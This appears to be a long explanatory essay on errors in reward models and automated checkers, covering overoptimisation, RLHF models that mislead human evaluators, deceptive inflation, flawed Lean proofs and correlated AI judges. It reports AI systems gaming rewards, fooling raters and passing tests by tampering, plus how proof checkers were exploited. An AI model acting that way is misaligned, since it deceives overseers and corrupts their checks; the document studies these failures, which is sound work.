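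When random labels are mixed with correct ones, the correct label is still the most common. Suppose a set of digit images has 100 random labels for every correct one. The random labels include about ten of each digit, so for images of a seven, about 11 labels in 101 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the other digits. With enough data, a network can detect that small difference. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in this example are wrong. The proof requires every wrong label to be equally likely.

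Suppose the labellers' only mistake is to read every seven with a bar through it as a two. Perhaps 99% of all labels are correct, but every barred seven is labelled wrong, and more data only makes the network more certain that it is a two. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also cope when wrong labels are biased towards easily confused classes. This bias is harmless as long as the right label is still the most common one for each kind of image.

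Test accuracy is also an average over ordinary images, whereas training against a reward model favours whatever scores highest. A network may classify 99% of ordinary images correctly, but a search for images that it scores highly as a two could still return mostly barred sevens.

Random mistakes in preference data appear mainly to increase the amount of data needed. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and randomly altered 33.6% of the labels, with a higher chance of altering those on close comparisons. The best true reward that optimisation could reach still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it did with perfect labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

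The same distinction matters when an automatic checker supplies the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of false positives and false negatives. If the mistakes are purely random, learning should be slower but still work, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than an incorrect one.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how predictable a checker's mistake was. When the checker always accepted wrong answers containing a certain trigger, "python", training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. One likely reason is that once the model can solve more than half of the problems, solving them earns more reward than a trick that works half the time.

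There are also systematic mistakes that the model cannot exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, describes programming tests that wrongly passed some bad solutions. These tests inflated the reward during training, but false positives did not increase over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems did not change. The synthesis also reports that AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A 19% rate of random mistakes should only slow learning, unless nearly all of them go in one direction, so the less accurate judges probably made mistakes that the model could learn to exploit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that noise in real data is often systematic, so experiments with random labels are a poor guide to practice.

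### Overoptimisation with perfectly correct labels

A reward model can have exploitable errors even if its training data contains no mistakes. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022, in the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised language models against those reward models.

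The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the change in gold score closely followed d·(α − γd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and γ are constants for a given reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, a gain that peaked at n = 32 (a divergence of 2.5) would be gone at n = 60,000 (a divergence of 10). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

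Larger reward models and more training data both delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A larger language model made little difference to where the peak came.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that if the error were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. They thought it declined mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The error then grows with length while quality does not, which makes error and quality dependent through a third factor. This mechanism could produce the dependence that Kwa and colleagues inferred from the light tails of open reward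 models.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data. As the models moved further from their starting point, GPT-4 preferred their answers more often at first and then less often, following the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

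These experiments measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels. They leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when a labeller prefers an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues also considered their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could do so.

### Do trained models become better at fooling people?

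Measuring the gap between labels and truth requires tasks with known answers and human evaluators who do not know them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge its answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers recruited 35 people for the questions and 10 students for the programs.

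One study compared each of its models before and after RLHF. Correctness barely improved, but people approved more of the outputs, including a larger share of the wrong ones.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
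| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues measured false positives only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The outputs were therefore equally bad in both cases, yet the average rating error rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the later outputs as on the earlier ones. The researchers also trained control models on true correctness, and the wrong outputs of those models misled people far less often.

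For the programming problems, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. On the questions, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently.

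In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to exploiting the reward, and may account for much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

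The criticism applies mainly to the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and it means the figures in the table are not reliable estimates of the effect's size. Even if the training setup was unsound, people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. Training on a reward that shares the evaluators' blind spots can therefore produce outputs that exploit them, but it is unclear how often this would happen in a sound setup.

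### When the rater sees only part of what happened

More time and care would have helped the evaluators in that study, but they would not help a rater who cannot see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper by Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues, analyzes this case mathematically. It assumes that raters provide unlimited comparisons, know they see only part of what happened, and rate the whole by their best guess. Unlimited data removes all random error, so the learned reward exactly matches how good things look to the rater on average.

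Emmons explained the result to Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, with the example of a child whose parents want a clean house. With numbers added, the child might have three options:

- Clean thoroughly: worth 10, but looks like 8, because the parents do not notice everything.
- Sweep the dirt under the couch: worth 3, looks like 9.
- Clean, but keep carrying the broom past the parents: worth 9, looks like 9.

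A child who wants to look good will either sweep dirt under the couch or parade the broom. The paper calls the first deceptive inflation, since it makes the parents overestimate the result. The second is overjustification, which corrects an underestimate but harms the real goal.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must happen whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best. The core of the proof is short:

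1. Compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. The first looks better on average, and its true quality is lower.
2. The average error, which is how good a policy looks minus how good it is, must therefore be larger for the policy that looks best.
3. The average error equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If it is larger, then the overestimates have grown, the underestimates have shrunk, or both.

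The same arithmetic applies to a rater who sees everything but misunderstands it, because these steps don't depend on why the rater is wrong. But a limited view explains why errors can remain even when raters are rational and data is unlimited. Lang and colleagues also show that a developer who knew exactly what raters saw and what they inferred from it could sometimes recover the true goal, but some ambiguity would usually remain.

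Deceptive inflation, as defined, does not require the AI to intend anything or to model the rater's beliefs. The AI can learn it by trial and error if behaviour that leaves a false impression earns more reward. Filan suggested that overjustification might even be welcome, because an AI that spends some effort on showing its work is easier to supervise and improve. The theorem does not include this benefit, since it considers only how well the AI does the task.

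### Errors that do no harm

Training does not exploit every error, and a few errors help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on rewards. These methods make an output more likely if its reward is above the model's current average and less likely if it is below. In the simplest case, the strength of this push is the output's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. A common output with a decent reward can therefore get a much stronger push than a rare output with an excellent one.

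In one experiment, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the model starts by giving the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is then −0.62. Training pushes each output up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That push is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre output and 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best one, so the mediocre output's lead grows.

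This advantage can persist. Once the model gives the mediocre output 99% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, the average reward is 0.78, and the pushes toward them are about 0.016 and 0.0002, respectively. Training has almost stopped, and the best output is rarer than it was at the start. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

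Now suppose the rater wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The starting average is −0.98, and only the best output scores above it, so the model moves straight towards that output. The rater's error, which is −1.8 on the mediocre output and zero on everything else, depends on quality and speeds up learning.

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error | When it matters | Effect |
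|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | Training can reach it | Harmful: the model may settle on the bad output |
| A bad output gets a middling reward | It starts out more common than the best output | Harmful: training can stall near it |
| An output gets a wrong reward below the model's starting average | It is not the best output | Usually harmless |
| A very rare output gets any wrong reward | Training is short enough | Almost harmless |
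| A mediocre output gets a low reward | It starts out more common than the best output | Can be helpful |

Shang and colleagues' result that errors on rare outputs are harmless covers a fixed amount of training. The first table in this section assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, which is why a one-in-a-million output could take over there. For the guarantee to hold, the output must be rarer the longer training runs. In a simple version of their bound, each extra unit of training time lowers the permitted starting probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The bound is cautious, but it gives little reassurance to a developer who plans to train for a long time.

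Helpful errors also help only in this kind of training. In best-of-n, there is no training for a mediocre answer to stall. If the rater scores a mediocre answer as low as the bad ones and the sample does not contain the best answer, the developer may end up with a bad answer instead of the mediocre one. A rater that is good for training a model could therefore be bad for choosing among its outputs.

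The theory assumes a much simpler setting than real training, with a single prompt, a simple model that assigns each output a fixed list of features, and exact averages instead of samples. The proof about stalling also assumes that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, reinforcing one can make the other more likely, and the delay may disappear. If their features are opposed, the model may never reach the best output.

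Even so, Shang and colleagues found the predicted stalling in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They asked it to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both led it to learn both. Partial credit sometimes worked better. A model that almost never satisfies both constraints gets no useful signal from an all-or-nothing reward.

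They also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would produce the best language model. Reward models are normally compared by how often they rank two answers correctly, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Ignoring mistakes that are harmless according to the theory usually improved the predictions, but their correlation with the actual gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In these tests, the "true" quality came from another reward model, so the results do not show how well the method would work with human judgements.

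## Does cheap checking, as with formal proofs, solve the problem?

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is almost a rater without errors, because a longer or stranger proof takes it more time but does not make it less accurate. In the complexity model, a reviewer's errors grew with a plan's complexity, but a proof assistant's would not. It therefore seems to be a rater with light-tailed errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises anyone selecting AI-written alignment plans to have either such a rater, a reason why training differs from selection, or a reason why dependence between error and quality works in their favour.

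### How Lean checks a proof

AI models wrote the best-known proofs of 2026 in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Checking a proof in Lean takes four steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
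2. The author writes a proof, using shortcuts that each stand for many small steps.
3. A large program, the elaborator, expands the shortcuts into a complete proof in a minimal language.
4. A much smaller program, the kernel, compares each step of the complete proof with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If there is a mistake in the second or third step, the kernel normally rejects the resulting proof, so nobody has to trust the author or the elaborator to reason correctly.

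The kernel's check does not depend on what a theorem is about. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns its two items in the opposite order. The kernel confirms that the first item is now a proof of B and the second is a proof of A, whatever A and B mean.

Checking takes little computation because the kernel handles only the finished proof. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, an author with ten plausible options at each of 30 steps faces 10^30 possible sequences, but the kernel checks only the 30 steps the author chose.

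Longer proofs do take more computation to check, and some short theorems have only very long proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that nanoda, an independently written checker, checked the proof in 28 minutes using 80 threads, or about 37 hours on a single thread.

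Human referees had a much harder time with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and after four years a panel of twelve referees was "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then started a project to produce a version that a computer could check, and the project took from 2003 to 2014.

For a long time, formal proofs took little effort to check but a great deal to write. AI models have removed much of the effort of writing them. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formal version of a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz found some of the code horrible, but soon realised that it did contain a proof. Bad writing would have lowered a human reviewer's rating, and good writing might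 have raised the rating of a false proof, but the quality of the writing doesn't affect the kernel's check.

### What people still have to trust

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena Project for formalising mathematics, published four questions on November 12, 2026 for anyone told that a proof has been "checked in Lean". As Xataka reports them, they are:

- Is the statement the right one?
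- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Riemann proof did well on all four. Its statement uses a one-line definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge had not written. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. A tool called comparator confirmed that the proof matched the statement, and every kernel accepted it.

Computers can do most of the checking for the last three questions. The first needs someone who understands the mathematics, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement means what someone intended. The Lean Language Reference explains this limit in *Validating a Lean Proof*.

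That guide sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday use, two blue check marks beside a theorem mean the kernel has accepted its proof. But an author can fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as a temporary assumption, and the marks still appear if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem relies on. Listing the theorem's axioms, the assumptions it ultimately rests on, reveals the gap.

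The strictest check uses comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statement, and the author then submits a proof. Comparator checks that the submitted statement and all its definitions exactly match the original, that several kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The guide recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The precaution makes sense even if the AI has no wish to deceive, because training it to produce accepted proofs rewards any proof that gets accepted, whether or not it is valid.

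Two incidents in 2026 show what can get past the weaker checks. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits explained how it produced a very short "proof" of the theorem that earned the blue check marks. The "proof" used a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. By its logical definition, the function returns an empty text when the requested position is impossibly far along, but the faster compiled version returned the whole text. It was therefore possible to prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel made no mistake, because the proof relied on the compiled program's answer as an assumption, which appeared in the list of axioms.

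The other flaw was in the kernel. It could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even under comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a small example. Nanoda did not have the same flaw, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel flaw and an unrelated flaw in nanoda.

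A flaw like this is equally easy to exploit for every statement, so it matters most for the hardest theorems. If a search exploits the flaw once in a billion attempts and finds a valid proof of a theorem once in 100 attempts, about one accepted proof in ten million would be invalid. If it finds a valid proof only once in ten billion attempts, ten out of every eleven accepted proofs would be invalid.

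The Riemann proof was checked with better safeguards. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers included two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, so code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

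### When the statement is wrong

Small details can give a formal statement an unintended meaning. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be about a different quantity from the one its author meant. Software requirements have the same problem. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does.

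Such mistakes are more common among accepted proofs than among attempts, because a wrong statement is often easier to prove than the right one. Suppose an AI model writes both statements and proofs, and 2% of its statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove. If it proves 90% of those and 1% of the others, then 65% of the theorems that Lean accepts contain such a mistake. The kernel has checked every proof correctly, but people's errors about what the results mean still depend heavily on quality. Comparator prevents this by requiring the statement to be set before the search begins, provided that whoever writes the statement gets it right.

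OpenAI's work on two Millennium Prize problems led to disputes about meaning. The first was over its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which it released in September 2026 as a paper with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem still stands, but anyone who studies the paper to understand the proof is reading an argument that Lean's kernel never checked.

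The second dispute is about whether the theorem supports the claims made about it. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and presented this as part of another prize problem. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a group of physicists assessed the work mainly by checking that the Lean statement matched the claims in words. Woit objects to the claims themselves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that under the official description of the prize problem, a weak form of existence does not count unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form.

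If Woit is right, the proof is valid and its formal statement matches the verbal description, but both describe an easier problem than the one people cared about. Checking for this took expert knowledge of the field. The same check was much easier for the Riemann hypothesis because its formal statement is short and was already in the library.

### When unchecked work competes with checked work

Even a perfect checker with perfect statements does not help if unchecked work can still be selected. The rater described earlier was exact about every good plan and off by v² in either direction on a bad plan of quality v. If every good plan came with a formal proof of its worth, none of the ratings would change, because the good plans were already rated correctly. A threshold of 20 would still admit almost only harmful plans.

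A developer might respond by adding a bonus to the rating of any plan with a proof. The table shows the average quality of the plans that pass.

| Bar | No bonus | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | −6.0 | −5.8 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |

Every fixed bonus fails at a high enough bar, because nothing limits how much this rater can overrate a bad plan. With a bar of 30 and a bonus of 15, a good plan passes only if it is worth more than 15, which is true of about one plan in 6.5 million. A bad plan passes if it is worth less than −6 and the rater happens to overrate it, which is true of about one plan in 1,600.

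Rejecting every plan that lacks a proof works wherever the bar is set. Among 1,000 plans, about 500 are good, and the best of those is worth 6.8 on average. The highest-rated of all 1,000 is worth about −6.

The strict rule gives worse results when few good plans have proofs. If only five of the 500 did, the best of the five would be worth 2.3 on average. A developer might then want to accept some plans without proofs, but with this rater that would bring back the harmful ones.

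On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The release mixed checked and unchecked work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

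It is unclear whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. The withdrawals suggest that the faulty results had no complete Lean proof of the right statement, because such a proof would have shown that the result held despite the sign error.

Mathematicians complained partly about the mixing of manuscripts that had Lean proofs with ones that didn't. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also helped to check the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about the results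 without Lean proofs.

Even if few of the unchecked results are wrong, they could still mislead readers who start with the most impressive ones. An invalid argument can appear to prove anything, not just what is true, so wrong results may make spectacular claims more often than correct ones do. For example, if 5% of 200 unchecked results are wrong, and 1% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones make a spectacular claim, there will be about two spectacular correct results and two spectacular wrong ones. A reader who picks a spectacular result will then pick a wrong one about half the time.

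Waiting for Lean proofs would avoid this, but in October it would have meant setting aside more than half of the results, most of which were probably right. That share falls as AI models get better at writing the proofs.

### Tests and other incomplete checks

Much useful work comes without a proof, but an automatic check can catch many of its errors. Programmers, for example, run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the right answers. Since the samples never cover every possible input, some wrong programs pass.

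How far one can trust a program that passes depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the tests. Let p be the chance that a model's output is correct, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that pass. Assume that every correct output passes. Out of N outputs, pN are correct and pass, while (1 − p)fN are incorrect and pass. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

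p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Success rate p | Accepted outputs that are correct, f = 1% | Accepted outputs that are correct, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

The tests are equally good in every row of a column, but an output that passes them is less likely to be correct on harder tasks, because the model produces fewer correct outputs and more incorrect ones that might pass. For 99% of passing outputs to be correct on a task that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, the tests must pass no more than about one incorrect output in 100,000.

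Retrying until an output passes does not help. With p = 0.1% and f = 1%, a developer would get an accepted output after about 91 attempts on average, but a correct one would take about 1,000. The accepted output would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

Still, 9% is much better than the 0.1% from choosing at random. If all incorrect outputs are equally likely to pass, however harmful they are, accepting only outputs that pass cannot be worse than choosing at random. It can be worse if the most harmful outputs are the most likely to pass.

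The difference can be large. Suppose one output in 1,000 solves the task and is worth 10 points. One in 100 passes by tampering with the tests and does damage worth −100 points. The rest fail the tests and are worth nothing. The false-positive rate is again about 1%. The average output is worth about −1 point, and the average accepted output is worth −90.

Training does not always find such outputs, as the flawed programming tests in *Checking the Checkers* showed.

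Tests and proofs can each find problems that the other misses. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an experiment on a file-compression library written in Lean, with formal proofs about its behaviour. Claude set up 16 programs that ran the library on automatically varied inputs nearly 106 million times over about 19 hours. They found one memory vulnerability and four inputs that crashed the library.

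According to the conclusion quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the proofs were valid, and the errors came from two bugs outside what they covered. One was in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which was assumed to be correct in the proofs. The other allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out.

Even if all 106 million runs had finished without a failure, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in 100 million such inputs cause one. That bound applies to inputs chosen at random, but an attacker would look for the exceptions, and training a model to pass tests similarly rewards it for finding them.

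### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

A developer who knows how often a checker is wrong can adjust the reward to compensate. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with AI agents that operate desktop software. Another AI model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had finished the task. Sumyk and Kosovan used a separate set of tasks to estimate the judge's false-positive rate f and its false-negative rate m, the share of successes it failed to recognise.

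They then replaced the judge's score r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with (r − f)/(1 − f − m). With f = 20% and m = 10%, the reward is 1.14 for an accepted task and −0.29 for a rejected one. The reward averages 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures, so it is unbiased.

With a separate model for each operating system, the agents' success rates rose from 8% to 20% on a set of Mac tasks, from 33% to 44% on Windows and from 28% to 43% on Linux. On average across the three systems, agents trained with corrected rewards scored 5.1 percentage points higher than those trained with uncorrected rewards.

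But the correction cannot distinguish a real success from a convincing failure. For any one operating system, it only shifts and stretches the judge's two scores, so an accepted output still gets a higher reward than a rejected one. The correction's advantage over the uncorrected rewards therefore probably comes from how the training algorithm responds to the size and sign of the rewards.

In the example with f = 20%, a type of failure that always looks finished in the last screenshot would receive a reward of 1.14 every time, while a real success would receive 1 on average because the judge sometimes misses it. The reward is unbiased for the mix of failures in the calibration tasks, but it becomes biased if training shifts the agent towards failures that the judge accepts. Repeating the calibration on the trained agent's outputs would reveal the shift, but it requires new labels from someone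 who knows which tasks succeeded.

### Plans that act on the world

A formal proof about a plan needs a precise statement of what the plan should achieve and assumptions about how the world works. For the ninety-page safety plan from the beginning, someone might prove that the new monitoring software records every alert it receives, assuming that the hardware works. It is much harder to state formally what it would mean for the retrained model to be safe, or for the incident team to respond well to an alert.

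Proofs of parts of a plan can still help. Suppose a plan's quality is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 1, and the reviewer rates each part with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 4. A plan whose two ratings sum to 6 then has an expected quality of 1.2. If a proof removes the error on one part, that expected quality rises to 2.

However, if the error on the unproved part is heavy-tailed, the proof does not protect against strong selection. The highest ratings will still come mostly from that error. The compression library shows how easily an important requirement can end up in the unproved part, even for software with a fairly clear purpose.

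Another approach is to work only on problems with a good measure of success, as Anthropic's automated alignment research did with its safety benchmarks. This meant nobody had to judge how promising a proposal looked, which experts barely agreed on.

A benchmark is an incomplete check, though, so the false-positive formula applies to it. If one fix in 1,000 really works, and 1% of the others raise the benchmark score without working more generally, only about one in eleven of the fixes that pass is real. A second benchmark that the agents never saw would raise this to about ten in eleven, if it also has a false-positive rate of 1% and a fix that wrongly passes the first benchmark is no more likely than any other failed fix to pass the second.

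That condition is doubtful when the same people wrote both benchmarks with the same idea of the failure in mind. If nobody has noticed a failure yet, no benchmark tests for it, so a fix could make that failure worse without lowering any score.

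## Do more judges cancel the error?

A developer who cannot correct a judge's mistakes might try to reduce them by averaging the ratings of several judges. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. That is a second independence assumption, separate from the one examined so far, that a judge's error is independent of the plan's quality. If ten judges all add the result of the same coin toss to their ratings, their errors are independent of quality, but their average is no more accurate than a single judge's rating.

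### How many judges is a panel worth?

Suppose J judges rate the same plan, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors consists of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by J, and so divides its variance by J², which leaves

σ²·(1 + (J − 1)r)/J.

If the judges' errors were unrelated, the variance of the panel's average would be σ²/J. When any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average is as precise as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)r) judges with unrelated errors, which is called the panel's effective number. Ten judges at r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a million such judges count as just under 2.

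| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula describes averages and can mislead when judges vote to accept or reject. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all plans, and no two judges' errors are correlated, so the effective number is 3. The majority is right 75% of the time if all three judges are wrong on a quarter of the plans and each judge is the only one wrong on another quarter, but only 25% of the time if all three are right on a quarter and each is the only one right on another quarter.

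Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often every model fails at once, a rate that limits what any vote can achieve. All 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%.

### How alike are language models' mistakes?

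*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli treated the majority answer of the hundred people who had answered each question as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.33 to 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

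On the main set, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty but with independent errors, and their majority was right 94% of the time. Even when all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this set and better on the other two, but identifying that judge requires labelled data. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and so did keeping only the best model from each family.

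Panels of people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same questions. This comparison favors people, because a mistake that most of them share is scored as correct. The gap between people and models also appears in forecasting, where events determine the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three forecasters count as 1.2 independent ones.

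*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. When both were wrong, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for those similarities.

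Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would sometimes make the same mistake. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. The 18 models still shared more mistakes than these two factors would explain.

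### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models as their agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For example, two models that each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

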